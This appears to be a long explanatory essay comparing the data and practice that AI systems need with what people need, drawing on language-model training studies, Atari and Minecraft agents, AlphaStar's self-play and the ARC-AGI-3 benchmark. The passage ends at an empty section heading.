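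The method, also called q0, reduces the computation needed to train an ensemble. During training, the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, rises and falls in cycles of two passes through the text. The network settles into a solution as the rate falls, and q0 saves a copy before the next rise moves the network towards a different solution. One training run therefore yields dozens of varied models. After an initial period, each new copy is also trained to match the predictions of the copy before it. Those predictions provide information beyond the text itself, such as which wrong words were nearly right. q0 then uses a small set of unseen text to set each copy's weight in the average.

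Most of the saving comes from older ideas. A plain ensemble of eight well-tuned networks had already reached about ten times the baseline's data efficiency. q0 matched the ensemble's loss with 56 passes through the text instead of 256, so its main contribution is to reduce the computation needed.

Such models are also still far from matching a person. The best q0 ensemble correctly answered 49 per cent of an easy set of school science questions, where guessing would score about 25 per cent. A thirteen-year-old, who has heard about as many words as these models had training tokens, would presumably do better, but would also have years of science lessons and everyday experience to draw on.

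This saving overlaps with the factor of seven or eight that Patel's calculation allows for size, because Slowrun's networks are already very large for their text, so the two shouldn't be multiplied. Even if they didn't overlap, the combined saving would be about 100-fold, far less than the gap between a leading model and a person, since the model trains on at least 100,000 times as much language as a person encounters.

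Researchers are still finding smaller improvements. Xu and colleagues trained models on normal text and, at the same time, on copies with random words hidden. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. Earlier studies had found that diffusion models, the type that produced the best new entry in BabyLM's larger track in 2025, beat ordinary models when text is scarce. Xu and colleagues found that the two types did about equally well when both had strong weight decay, so the earlier advantage was mostly due to poor tuning of the ordinary models.

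### Artificial text

Developers can also get more out of a small amount of text by having a model add to it. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model rewrite each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times in the style of an encyclopedia. Adding the rewrites to the originals worked as well as having 1.48 times as much real text. Joining all the versions of a document into one long document raised this to 1.64 times. The best method split each document into pieces, inserted explanations of how each piece leads to the next, and reached 1.80 times.

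These figures leave out the roughly 15 trillion tokens used to train the Llama model, just as BabyLM's word count leaves out a teacher model's training data. Kim and colleagues think a generator trained only on the small text could give similar gains if there were enough of that text, but they have not shown this.

Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang et al. introduced in 2025, comes closer to such a test. As Knoche describes it, the method finds pairs of related documents in the training text, trains a model to write one from the other, and then uses that model to write new documents. The generator learns only from the original training text, although a separate model finds the pairs. In tests with models of 3 and 6 billion parameters and up to a trillion training tokens, the method recovered up to about 60 per cent of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much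 new text would have brought. The first extra text usually helps most, so matching that gain would probably take less than 12 times as much text. The runs were thousands of times larger than Slowrun's 100 million tokens, which makes the result more relevant to commercial models.

Artificial data does not have to resemble language to be useful. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change step by step, each according to its neighbours and a shared rule. Lee et al. (2026) generated random rules, turned the changing grids into sequences of tokens, and trained a network to predict them before it was trained on text. The idea is that a network that has to work out a new rule from each sequence will learn skills that help with language. Training on 164 million of these tokens first lowered the final perplexity of a 1.6-billion-parameter model, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next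 token, by 5.7 per cent.

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, at first reproduced this result, with an improvement of 5.4 per cent. They then changed the random values from which the network's token representations start. Both versions improved, but the one without automata improved more and closed the gap, so the original gain had depended on poor starting values.

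They also tested training on automata and on artificial languages made of nested brackets, using networks with better starting values. Adding this training to a fixed amount of text helped with 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, but not with a billion. When the total amount of computation was fixed, dividing it between artificial data and text never gave better predictions than using it all on text. Even with only 100 million tokens of text available, going over them again was more useful than any artificial data they tried. The networks also forgot much of what they had learned from the automata when they were then trained on text. Mixing the two throughout training prevented the forgetting but brought no significant improvement in language.

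This weakens the hope that a low-compute artificial prior could replace most of a model's training text. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich showed that a network can learn to read with no language in its training, but their result does not mean that a normally trained model would need much less text. The small gains at 50 and 100 million tokens are still interesting, because a child hears about that much language.

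### Cheaper training is a different kind of progress

Compute efficiency has risen quickly, meaning that developers need much less computing power than before to reach a given level of performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms raise it about sixfold a year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in what models can do.

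These gains don't show that models need less data. The Chinchilla paper recommended smaller models and more text, which improved compute efficiency but reduced data efficiency. q0 does the reverse. Better-chosen training data can also save computing power without changing how well the model learns from each page. Patel doubts that sample efficiency in training has improved much in recent years and attributes most of the progress to more and better data. Developers had little reason to work on sample efficiency while new text was plentiful. Knoche points out that repeating text up to four times works almost as well as using the same amount of new text, but companies usually found new text cheaper.

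Some designs reduce both the text and the computing power a model needs. A looped transformer sends each token through the same layers more than once, so it does more computation without adding parameters. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (2026) reports that a looped design at the 700-million-parameter scale needed 233 billion tokens to match an ordinary one trained on 400 billion, a 1.7-fold saving. In *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026), models that used their layers twice also needed less computing power in total, because the saving in text outweighed the extra computation per token. The ordinary models in this comparison were trained on several times more text than Chinchilla's rule recommends. Looping four times was a less efficient use of computing power than looping twice.

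Investors are betting that larger gains are possible. Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco laboratory founded in late 2025, is looking for ways to train AI with less data and computing power. It raised $180 million in its first round in January and $1 billion in October, according to *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026). It has no product on sale, and Stanciuc mentions no published research. The article describes only one project in any detail, the company's own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips, which would save computing power but not data.

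## Atari and Minecraft

Developers of language models can train on roughly a tenth as much text if they use more computing power on each page. Researchers who train programs to play video games have used the same approach to reduce the experience needed by a much larger factor.

Plaat (2020) writes in *Learning to Play* that most researchers thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate for games until 2013, when one learned to play Atari games from screen pixels. The best-known version, the DQN of 2015, trained on each game, including Frostbite, for 200 million frames, or more than 900 hours, compared with about two hours for the professional player.

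### Two hours per game

Atari 100k, a test that Kaiser et al. proposed in 2020, gives a program about as much practice as that player had. The program starts from scratch in each of 26 games and may take 100,000 actions. It holds each action for four frames, so it gets 400,000 frames, or an hour and 51 minutes of play. Researchers then put all the games on one scale:

human-normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

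The random score is what a program earns by pressing buttons at random. An agent at 0 does no better than that program, and an agent at 1 matches the professional.

The choice of games favours the machines a little. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) notes that none of the 26 games needs advanced exploration or memory. They don't include Montezuma's Revenge, a treasure hunt that became notorious for defeating reinforcement learning programs.

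SimPLe, the first agent designed for the test, averaged less than half the human score. In 2021, EfficientZero reached a mean of 1.90 and a median of 1.16. According to *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), no agent had previously beaten the human player on both measures after two hours of play. DQN, trained on 500 times as much data, had a mean of 2.20 and a median of 0.96 on the same games.

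### How the agent practises

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced EfficientZero's successor, a good example of model-based reinforcement learning. The algorithm repeats four steps throughout training.

The model uses one network to compress the screen into a list of numbers, called a latent state. A second network takes that state and an action, and predicts the next state and the reward. Training compares these predictions with what really happened, up to five moves ahead. Because the model only has to predict a compressed version of the next screen, it can ignore details that don't affect play.

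Before each real move, the agent searches ahead inside this model. A policy network, which reflects how the agent currently tends to act, suggests up to eight actions. The agent uses 16 simulated steps to test them, dropping weaker candidates along the way and spending the remaining steps on the better ones. A value network estimates how many more points the agent would score from where each simulation stops.

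The search usually finds a better move than the policy network would choose alone. Training therefore pushes the policy towards the search's choice, so the next search starts from better candidate moves.

The agent also stores its real moves and repeatedly searches again from those moments with its latest model, so it learns more from the same experience. The points that followed an old move partly reflect how badly the agent played afterwards, so for older moves EfficientZero V2 replaces them with what its current search predicts. Early in training, it relies on the points actually scored because the model is still too inaccurate for this.

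### Where people still win

EfficientZero V2 reached a mean of 2.43 times the human score and a median of 1.29. (The mean and median calculated from the individual game scores are 2.68 and 1.23, a discrepancy Wang and colleagues don't explain.) It beat the professional in 15 games and lost in 11.

| Game | Professional | EfficientZero V2 | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 30.5 | 400 | 13.8 |
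| Demon Attack | 1,971 | 22,774 | 12.4 |
| Pong | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Kangaroo | 3,035 | 1,887 | 0.6 |
| Frostbite | 4,335 | 1,136 | 0.25 |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

The mean overstates the agent's typical performance. Five games (Breakout, Demon Attack, Asterix, Krull and Boxing) account for two thirds of the total, and the other 21 average about 1.1. The agent does best in games where points come quickly and depend on fast, accurate reactions. In Breakout, for example, the player bats a ball at a wall of bricks and scores with almost every hit.

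Several of the games EfficientZero V2 lost give rewards only after a long series of correct moves. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross ten lanes of traffic to score a point. Random play never gets it across, so an agent that starts by playing randomly may never encounter a reward. In Private Eye, the player drives around a city collecting clues and returning stolen goods. In Frostbite, EfficientZero V2 reached a quarter of the professional's score after its two hours, far less than Lake's co-author scored in five minutes.

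Rare rewards don't explain every loss. Alien, Amidar and Ms. Pac-Man are maze games with frequent points, and people still scored far higher in all three. Other agents did better in some of the games. One called BBF narrowly beat the professional at Chopper Command and scored more than twice as much at Kangaroo. But in nine games, no agent in the comparison matched the professional.

The human standard isn't very high either. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also compares agents with human world records, using a scale that limits the effect of extreme scores. The best agent's mean was 112 times the two-hour human score, but on this scale it averaged 77 per cent of the world record.

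Newer agents haven't clearly improved on EfficientZero V2 (2024). *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) reports a mean of 1.62 and a median of 0.77, a record for agents that use a world model without searching ahead. *Simulus* (2025) reports a mean of 1.65. No 2026 result appears to beat EfficientZero V2, though some of the work now has other aims. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), for example, describes a single model that learned all 26 games, with a mean of 1.10.

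Making the network larger doesn't reliably help. Feigenbaum and colleagues enlarged BBF, which has no world model for planning, to about five times its normal size, and its average over the middle half of the scores fell from 0.84 to 0.72. When they instead averaged the estimates of five normal-sized networks, the score rose to 0.96, but this took eight times as much computation. Kim and colleagues also found that ensembles did better than a single larger network when text was scarce. Both results weaken the idea that the brain learns quickly just because it is big. However, Feigenbaum and colleagues didn't retune the settings for the larger network, and Kim and colleagues showed that retuning can matter a lot.

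Outside the 26 games, researchers still use as much data as DQN did. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) tests agents on ten games from a harder set and trains them for 200 million frames on each.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is a harder test of long-range planning than most Atari games. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a series of tools, mine stone and iron, smelt the iron and dig deep underground. The world is different every time. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes to do this, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

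*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first program to find diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data or a special training curriculum. It learned a world model and trained its policy on play simulated by that model. Every copy found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours at the game's normal speed. A person takes 20 minutes, but the comparison isn't fair because that figure is for someone who already knows the game. Nobody has reported how long complete beginners take without looking anything up or asking a friend.

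*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that did not play Minecraft until its final test. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded games by paid players, in three stages. First, the world model learned to predict the next video frames from earlier frames and the player's actions. The agent then learned to copy the players and to recognise when they had completed one of 20 tasks, such as making a wooden pickaxe. Finally, it practised those tasks by reinforcement learning inside the world model.

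In the test, Dreamer 4 played 1,000 hour-long games. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent of them and an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent, or about seven games. This is far below the skill of an experienced player, who could find more than 7,000 diamonds in the time covered by the recordings. Hafner and colleagues also gave the agent a fixed sequence of tasks leading up to the diamond, so it didn't have to work out the order itself.

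The imagined practice did raise success rates above those of the same agent trained only to copy people, most of all for the hardest items. An agent built on Gemma 3, a pretrained model that had learned from far more text and images, made an iron pickaxe in only 11 per cent of games. OpenAI's earlier agent had copied 270,000 hours of YouTube play and seldom got further than making sticks.

A person also tested Dreamer 4's world model by trying to carry out 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. The model responded correctly in 14. The best earlier model did so in 5, and tended to add large structures the player had never built. But Dreamer 4's world model has a memory of less than ten seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change by themselves.

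Most of the video didn't need a record of which buttons the player pressed. With those records for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the world model got between 85 and 100 per cent of the benefit of having them all, depending on the measure of picture quality. With ten hours, it got between 53 and 75 per cent. In another test, the records covered only the ordinary landscape, and the game's two other regions, which look very different, appeared only in video without records. The model still got more than three quarters of the benefit in those regions. This suggests that a program could learn how the world works mainly from ordinary video, which is plentiful, and learn what its own controls do from a small amount of video with records. But these tests measured prediction, and the agent that found diamonds also had to learn to copy the players' actions.

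### Does imagined practice count?

Byrnes objects to using such agents as evidence that machines can learn as quickly as people. Byrnes's example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, which trained on 40 million games against itself. If somebody showed that AlphaZero needed only 100 games on a real board to learn the rules and could simulate the rest, Byrnes would find that interesting, but would still see the 40 million games as an important fact about how it learns.

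According to its published settings, EfficientZero V2 goes back to 256 stored moments for each real move in training and runs a search of 16 simulated steps from each. Over 100,000 real moves, that makes about 410 million imagined ones, or 7,600 hours of play at Atari's normal speed. DQN, the agent from 2015, had more than 8,000 hours of practice at Frostbite, counting its replays. If imagined and replayed moves count as practice, the 500-fold saving almost disappears. The comparison is crude, since an imagined move doesn't teach the same thing as a replayed one, but it shows that much of the saving in real play came from extra computation.

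People also rehearse, and Knoche thinks the brain probably learns through some form of model-based reinforcement learning too. Byrnes replies that people who play chess in their heads aren't paying attention to what is in front of them. Their rehearsal takes waking hours already counted in the human total, whereas the agent's comes on top of its two hours. This argument would fail if people also ran simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, which Byrnes finds implausible. To match EfficientZero V2, the brain would have to imagine play about 4,000 times faster than it happens. Nobody has measured anything of the kind, but people may not need such fast rehearsal, because they can draw on decades of earlier practice when they start a new game.

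Byrnes accepts that these methods matter to anyone with plenty of computing power and little data. Their defenders usually argue that real experience is often the scarce resource. A half-trained robot can break things, and somebody has to reset the scene after every attempt, while simulated steps need only computer time. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) makes this argument for an agent that carries out household tasks described in text. Trained with the help of a world model, the agent did better after 102,000 real steps than a standard agent did after 150,000. The training needed extra processors, but the finished agent runs without the world model.

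Experience is plentiful in Atari, since a computer can run the games with little computing power and far faster than a person plays them. Atari 100k's two-hour limit makes it useful practice for problems such as robotics, where experience really is scarce, but the benchmark can't show that AI has caught up with the brain as a learner.

### What people bring to a new game

Someone who sees Freeway for the first time already knows that roads are for crossing and cars are dangerous. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this knowledge helps. They built a short game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a monster, and takes a key to a door. Then they changed its appearance without changing the route to the goal. Each version had 120 players, who were told only which keys to press.

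| Change to the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Background patterns disguise platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Disguised platforms and ladders, no two alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
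| Plain blocks hidden among many decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues hidden together | 20 minutes | 40 |

The most useful knowledge was very general. Players did worse when they couldn't tell where the objects were than when they couldn't tell what the objects meant. With all the cues hidden, they moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay, and the 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty.

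They also gave a simpler game to a reinforcement learning agent with a built-in preference for novelty. The agent needed about 4 million actions, both with the normal pictures and with meaningless textures. People needed about 3,000 actions with the pictures and 6,500 with the textures, so the textures reduced the gap from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600. Hiding every cue would presumably reduce it further, but the agent could not solve the harder game that took people 20 minutes.

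Players in the 20-minute version still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could barely finish the game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. The experiment therefore shows that priors explain a large part of people's speed, but not how fast people would be without any. Priors can also mislead. In another game, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, while an agent moving at random found hidden rewards on the way and scored nearly four times as much.

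The opposite experiment is to give a machine the knowledge people have. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent called EMPA that starts with concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals. It assumes that objects of the same colour behave alike and that objects affect each other only on contact. It works out the rules that best explain what it observes, such as "blue pushes red" or "touching yellow is fatal". It then plans how to touch kinds of objects it hasn't tried yet, and uses its rules to simulate a way to win.

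Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, in which every object was a plain coloured block. They measured efficiency as the share of levels completed multiplied by the number of levels completed per step. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games and higher than theirs on about two thirds. A later version of DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game with a key, a door and dangerous creatures, people and EMPA finished within 500 steps. The DQN agent needed 100,000 steps to win four levels and never won the fifth.

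EMPA had considerable help. It received a list of objects and their positions, so it didn't have to interpret images. It also looked for rules in the same programming language that the designers used to write the games. With ten kinds of object, that language allows about 3.6 × 10^37 different games, but 125 well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any one of them. A network that starts with millions of adjustable parameters has a far larger space to search. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether EMPA's approach would work in an environment that fits its assumptions less well.

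Knowledge about objects wasn't enough by itself, either. With random exploration in place of its planned exploration, EMPA failed on about as many games as the DQN agent. People's advantage may therefore lie partly in how they choose what to try next, which is closer to a learning method than to a stock of facts. EfficientZero V2 did badly on Frostbite and Private Eye, which seem to require this skill.

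People can also explore much less if they ask someone who has played before. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) extended EMPA's approach so that an agent could use written advice. A language model estimates how likely a player would be to write a piece of advice, such as "avoid yellow", under each possible set of rules. The agent then treats the advice as evidence, along with what it sees. In tests on ten games, advice from earlier players helped both people and the agent learn faster and take fewer risks, and each could learn from the other's advice.

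EMPA's main weakness as a model for future AI is that its designers supplied the priors by hand. A system could perhaps learn them instead. *Reason to Play* (2026) reports that the best reasoning language models, which learned their general knowledge mostly from text, solve unfamiliar games in about as many steps as people do.

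## StarCraft II and parallel simulation

StarCraft II is a war game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. A match lasts about ten minutes. An Atari joystick and button allow at most 18 different actions. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports that a StarCraft II player has about 10^26 to choose from at every step. Their program, DeepMind's AlphaStar, reached the game's highest league in 2019 after more practice than any person could fit into a lifetime.

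### Why AlphaStar had to copy people first

The number of actions is so large because each one has several parts. The player picks one of several hundred types of action, such as moving or building, then any group of units to carry it out, then a target. The target can be another unit or a point on the map. AlphaStar also selects how long to wait before it next receives information about the game.

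AlphaStar chooses the parts of an action one after another, each based on those already chosen, so it never compares all 10^26 options. A language model writes a sentence token by token in much the same way. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it can write 10^25 different five-token sequences, so a huge action space isn't an obstacle in itself.

The harder problem is finding a good plan by trial and error. Suppose a program has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so it learns to avoid them. To discover that aircraft are useful, it would have to take thousands of suitable actions in a row by chance. Its main reward is for a win, a draw or a loss and comes only at the end of the game, so it doesn't help along the way.

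DeepMind therefore began by training AlphaStar to imitate people. It learned to predict the players' actions in 971,000 recorded games by people in the top 22 per cent. At ten minutes each, those games come to 18.5 years of continuous play. Imitation alone put AlphaStar above 84 per cent of ranked players.

Vinyals and colleagues also tested training without human games, using one map and a shorter run. At AlphaStar's usual pace, that run was still about 117 years of play. The agent trained this way reached a rating of 149, on a scale where a program that never acts gets 0 and the easiest built-in opponent gets 418. Imitation alone reached 936, and practice after imitation raised that only to 1,020. Penalizing the agent for straying from human habits raised the rating to 1,400, and also rewarding it for following strategies taken from human games brought it to 1,540. So human play guided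 AlphaStar's exploration throughout training.

### Thirteen thousand years in 44 days

After the imitation stage, AlphaStar learned by playing against versions of itself. Simple self-play can cycle through the same strategies, because strategy A may beat B, and B beat C, while C beats A. DeepMind trained a league of twelve agents to prevent this. Three were main agents, one for each of the game's races, and the other nine were exploiters, which looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole.

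Vinyals and colleagues don't report how much the league played in total, but they describe the method in enough detail to estimate it. Each agent's learning system processed about 50,000 steps a second and used each step twice, so about 25,000 of them were new. A step covered 0.369 seconds of game time on average.

12 agents × 25,000 steps × 0.369 seconds ≈ 110,000 seconds of play per second

110,000 × 44 days ≈ 4.9 million days ≈ 13,300 years

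The league therefore gathered experience about 110,000 times faster than real time and played roughly 700 million games. These estimates assume that "replayed twice" means the system used each step twice in total. If it used each step three times, the total experience falls to about 8,900 years.

The number of matches provides a rough check. Each agent played 16,000 matches at once, or 192,000 across the league. At normal speed, these would have produced about 23,000 years of play in 44 days. By this estimate, a typical match ran at a little over half normal speed, and all the acceleration came from running many matches in parallel. AlphaStar practised in the game itself, unlike the best Atari agents, which plan inside a learned model.

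### Checking the 2,500-fold gap

Bouchard uses AlphaStar to argue that general AI is far away. Bouchard estimates that AlphaStar had 60,000 years of self-play, and deliberately overestimates a professional's practice by assuming 16 hours of play a day from birth to age 35, or about 23 years in total. AlphaStar's figure is about 2,600 times as large, which Bouchard gives as "more than 2,500x".

The skill levels are close enough for the comparison. AlphaStar was rated between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on the race it played, while Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player who advised DeepMind, averaged 6,336. But 60,000 years is about 4.5 times what the published method implies. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced an earlier version in January of that year, gave a far lower figure of up to 200 years of experience for each agent. Vinyals also said roughly 200 years in an interview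 for Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*.

The table compares these figures with Bouchard's 23 years and with 10,000 hours, a rule of thumb for the practice an expert needs.

| AlphaStar's self-play | Relative to 23 years | Relative to 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 years (Bouchard) | 2,600 times | 53,000 times |
| 13,300 years (all twelve agents) | 580 times | 12,000 times |
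| 1,100 years (one agent) | 48 times | 970 times |
| 200 years (Vinyals) | 9 times | 180 times |

Counting the whole league makes sense for measuring what it took to train AlphaStar, but a single agent seems a fairer comparison with one professional. The 23 years leave out the practice of the professional's opponents, who were also learning, and of the generations of players who worked out strategies that a beginner can now look up. With a single agent, the gap is probably nearer a thousand than 2,500. Bouchard's basic point still holds, because nobody believes that professionals have really played for 23 years, stopping only to sleep.

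### Opponents who adapt

Bouchard also argues that a skill includes adjusting to change. AlphaStar stopped learning when DeepMind finished training it, but its opponents could study its habits. Bouchard thinks a program might win a best-of-five match against a professional but would lose a best-of-100 match spread over a month.

Nobody has played that match against AlphaStar. Bouchard cites some top players' conjecture that its win rate levelled off because the few hundred Grandmasters in each region kept meeting it and learned to beat it. The official test gave them little chance to do so, because the final version played 30 games with each race, anonymously and from several accounts. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't measure how it would fare against people who could play it repeatedly.

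An earlier human win over AlphaStar may not show how much the player had learned, because he faced a different version of the agent. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the world's strongest players, lost 5–0 to AlphaStar in December 2018 and then won an exhibition game in January. 9to5Google reports that he had more time to analyse the agent before the second match. But the December version could see all the visible units on the map at once, while the January version had to move a camera around, as people do, and DeepMind had trained it for only seven days.

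The evidence from Go is much stronger. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, which plays far better than any person. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could easily beat their program. Its most effective strategy was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surround the ring, which KataGo didn't defend until it was too late.

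Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick with very little practice and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo in 2023 without a computer's help during play. Training KataGo against the known attack didn't stop new attacks from beating it. These results support Bouchard's claim that people can exploit a program that has stopped learning. They don't show that people would have found the weakness by themselves, since a machine discovered it by playing KataGo an enormous number of times.

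AlphaStar may have been harder to exploit than KataGo, because its league included agents trained only to find weaknesses in other agents. These exploiters became less successful against the main agents as training went on. That is encouraging, but the exploiters were trained in the same league and could have missed the same weaknesses as the other agents.

### Would more practice take too much electricity?

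Bouchard's argument from physical limits concerns language models. Many of these models now learn by reinforcement on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Bouchard says that scaling this training up by as much again as companies already have would take five times the world's annual electricity output and a million data centres.

The estimate comes from Ord's 2025 preprint, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, which uses OpenAI's charts of scores on a mathematics exam. Moving from 20 to 80 per cent took about 100 times as much computing power when it was used for reasoning about each question, but about 10,000 times as much when it was used for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore needed an increase in computing power of twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain.

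Ord uses two earlier estimates that 1,000 times as much thinking helps about as much as a pretraining run 100 times larger, which is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. Doubling the orders of magnitude for reinforcement learning turns that 1,000 into a million. Reinforcement learning already took up about half of the training compute for Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, so a further million-fold increase would multiply the total by about a million. Grok 4 trained on 200,000 chips in one data centre, and a million such data centres would need five years of the world's electricity.

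The arithmetic is sound. The world generates about 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, so Ord's figure implies about 150 gigawatt-hours for Grok 4, which is what 200,000 chips would use in a month at a kilowatt each. The relationship between training and performance is much less certain, because it comes from a few charts, mostly for one kind of mathematics problem.

Bouchard also wrongly describes the result of the extra training as a modest gain that users might not even notice. Ord estimates that the million-fold increase would bring an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. His estimate suggests that companies can't get many more such improvements by scaling up the same training. But it doesn't limit what better algorithms could do, and Jared Kaplan says they have been the main source of recent progress.

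Ord's explanation for the poor returns applies to StarCraft too. For each unit of computing power, a language model gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information from reinforcement learning as from next-token prediction. A StarCraft game can involve thousands of actions, but a win or a loss provides about one bit of information about all of them. Even so, DeepMind needed only 384 of its specialised processors to train the whole league. Simulating games takes so little computing power that even a very inefficient way of learning can be practical.

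### When copies can replace efficient learning

AlphaStar could make up for slow learning because StarCraft II suits parallel simulation unusually well. The simulator was perfect, since the practice games and the real matches ran on the same software. Simulated roads and robots only approximate real ones, so a program can learn habits in simulation that fail in the real world. The simulator was also cheap. If each hour of play had cost one dollar, 13,300 years of play would have cost about $117 million.

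The reward was also clear, because the game software determines who won and no expert has to judge whether AlphaStar played well. A simulator without a reliable score would produce thousands of years of experience with no indication of what to learn from it.

The task also has to stay the same for long enough to make the training worthwhile. A few weeks before the final test, the game's publisher changed the set of maps used in official matches. DeepMind didn't retrain AlphaStar and used only the four of the seven maps that it had already trained on, though a professional would have been expected to learn the other three.

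Finally, developers must be able to combine what the copies learn. The copies of each AlphaStar agent sent their match results to one central network and received its updated parameters every ten seconds, so one copy's discovery could soon improve all the others. This works less well when copies learn different things, such as the habits of different customers, or when privacy rules prevent sharing.

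Even when all of this holds, copies can't shorten a process that has to run its course. Suppose learning takes R rounds, each of which builds on the results of the one before, and a result takes at least a time w to arrive. The total time T then has a lower limit:

T ≥ R × w

The formula doesn't include the number of copies. More copies provide more results in each round, which makes the lessons more reliable and may reduce the number of rounds, but the next round still can't start until the results are in. At the speed estimated above, a ten-minute StarCraft game took about 17 minutes, so about 3,600 games could be played one after another in 44 days. If each game had taken a year, the same sequence would have taken about 3,600 years, whether 192,000 copies were running or a billion. When results take that long, more computing power can't easily make up for needing more rounds.

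### Go, software and a drug trial

Three kinds of task show how much the conditions can differ.

| | Go | Software with automatic checks | Drug trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, faithful simulator | Yes | Usually | No |
| Clear reward | Yes | For whatever the checks cover | Often, but late |
| Stable task | The rules are, opponents aren't | Until users want something else | Mostly |
| Results can be combined | Yes | Yes | Yes, across patients |
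| Wait for a result | Minutes or less | Seconds to hours | Months to years |

Go meets the conditions almost perfectly. A computer can reproduce the rules exactly and score a finished game immediately, which is why programs could master it through self-play. KataGo still lost games to an opponent with a different style, because its practice games had prepared it for opponents that played like itself.

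Software allows nearly the same kind of parallel practice. A developer can copy a program onto thousands of machines, have an AI system attempt the same repair on each, and run tests to see which attempts worked. Practice is slower than in Go, though. Compiling code and running its tests can hold up training, according to notes on Jack Morris's *How to scale RL to 10^26 FLOPs*. The reward is also less complete, because a repair can pass every test and still leave code that nobody can maintain, a fault that may take a year to show. Parallel practice should therefore help most with well-specified repairs and least with decisions about what to build.

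A drug trial already runs in parallel, because hundreds or thousands of patients take the treatment at the same time. Adding patients makes the result more precise, but a trial that measures five-year survival still takes five years. AI systems can propose more drugs and design better trials, but they can't practise on a simulated patient until somebody builds one that responds to new drugs as real people do.

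Researchers can sometimes avoid the wait by measuring something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour. AlphaStar similarly learned to predict the winner partway through a game and used those predictions to improve its play, but it could check them against about 700 million finished games. Medicine has far fewer finished trials, and an early sign can mislead. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs known to suppress irregular heartbeats, and this effect seemed likely to save lives. However, patients who took the drugs died at a higher rate than those who took a placebo.

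## ARC-AGI-3: learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 135 small puzzle games that come without instructions or a stated goal. Players meet each game for the first time during the test, whereas AlphaStar's league played about 700 million games before its final test. The benchmark is run by ARC Prize, a foundation co-founded by François Chollet, who defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent. In November a model scored 100 per cent, which means roughly that it learned the games in no more moves than a typical person who solved them.

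### The games and their human testers

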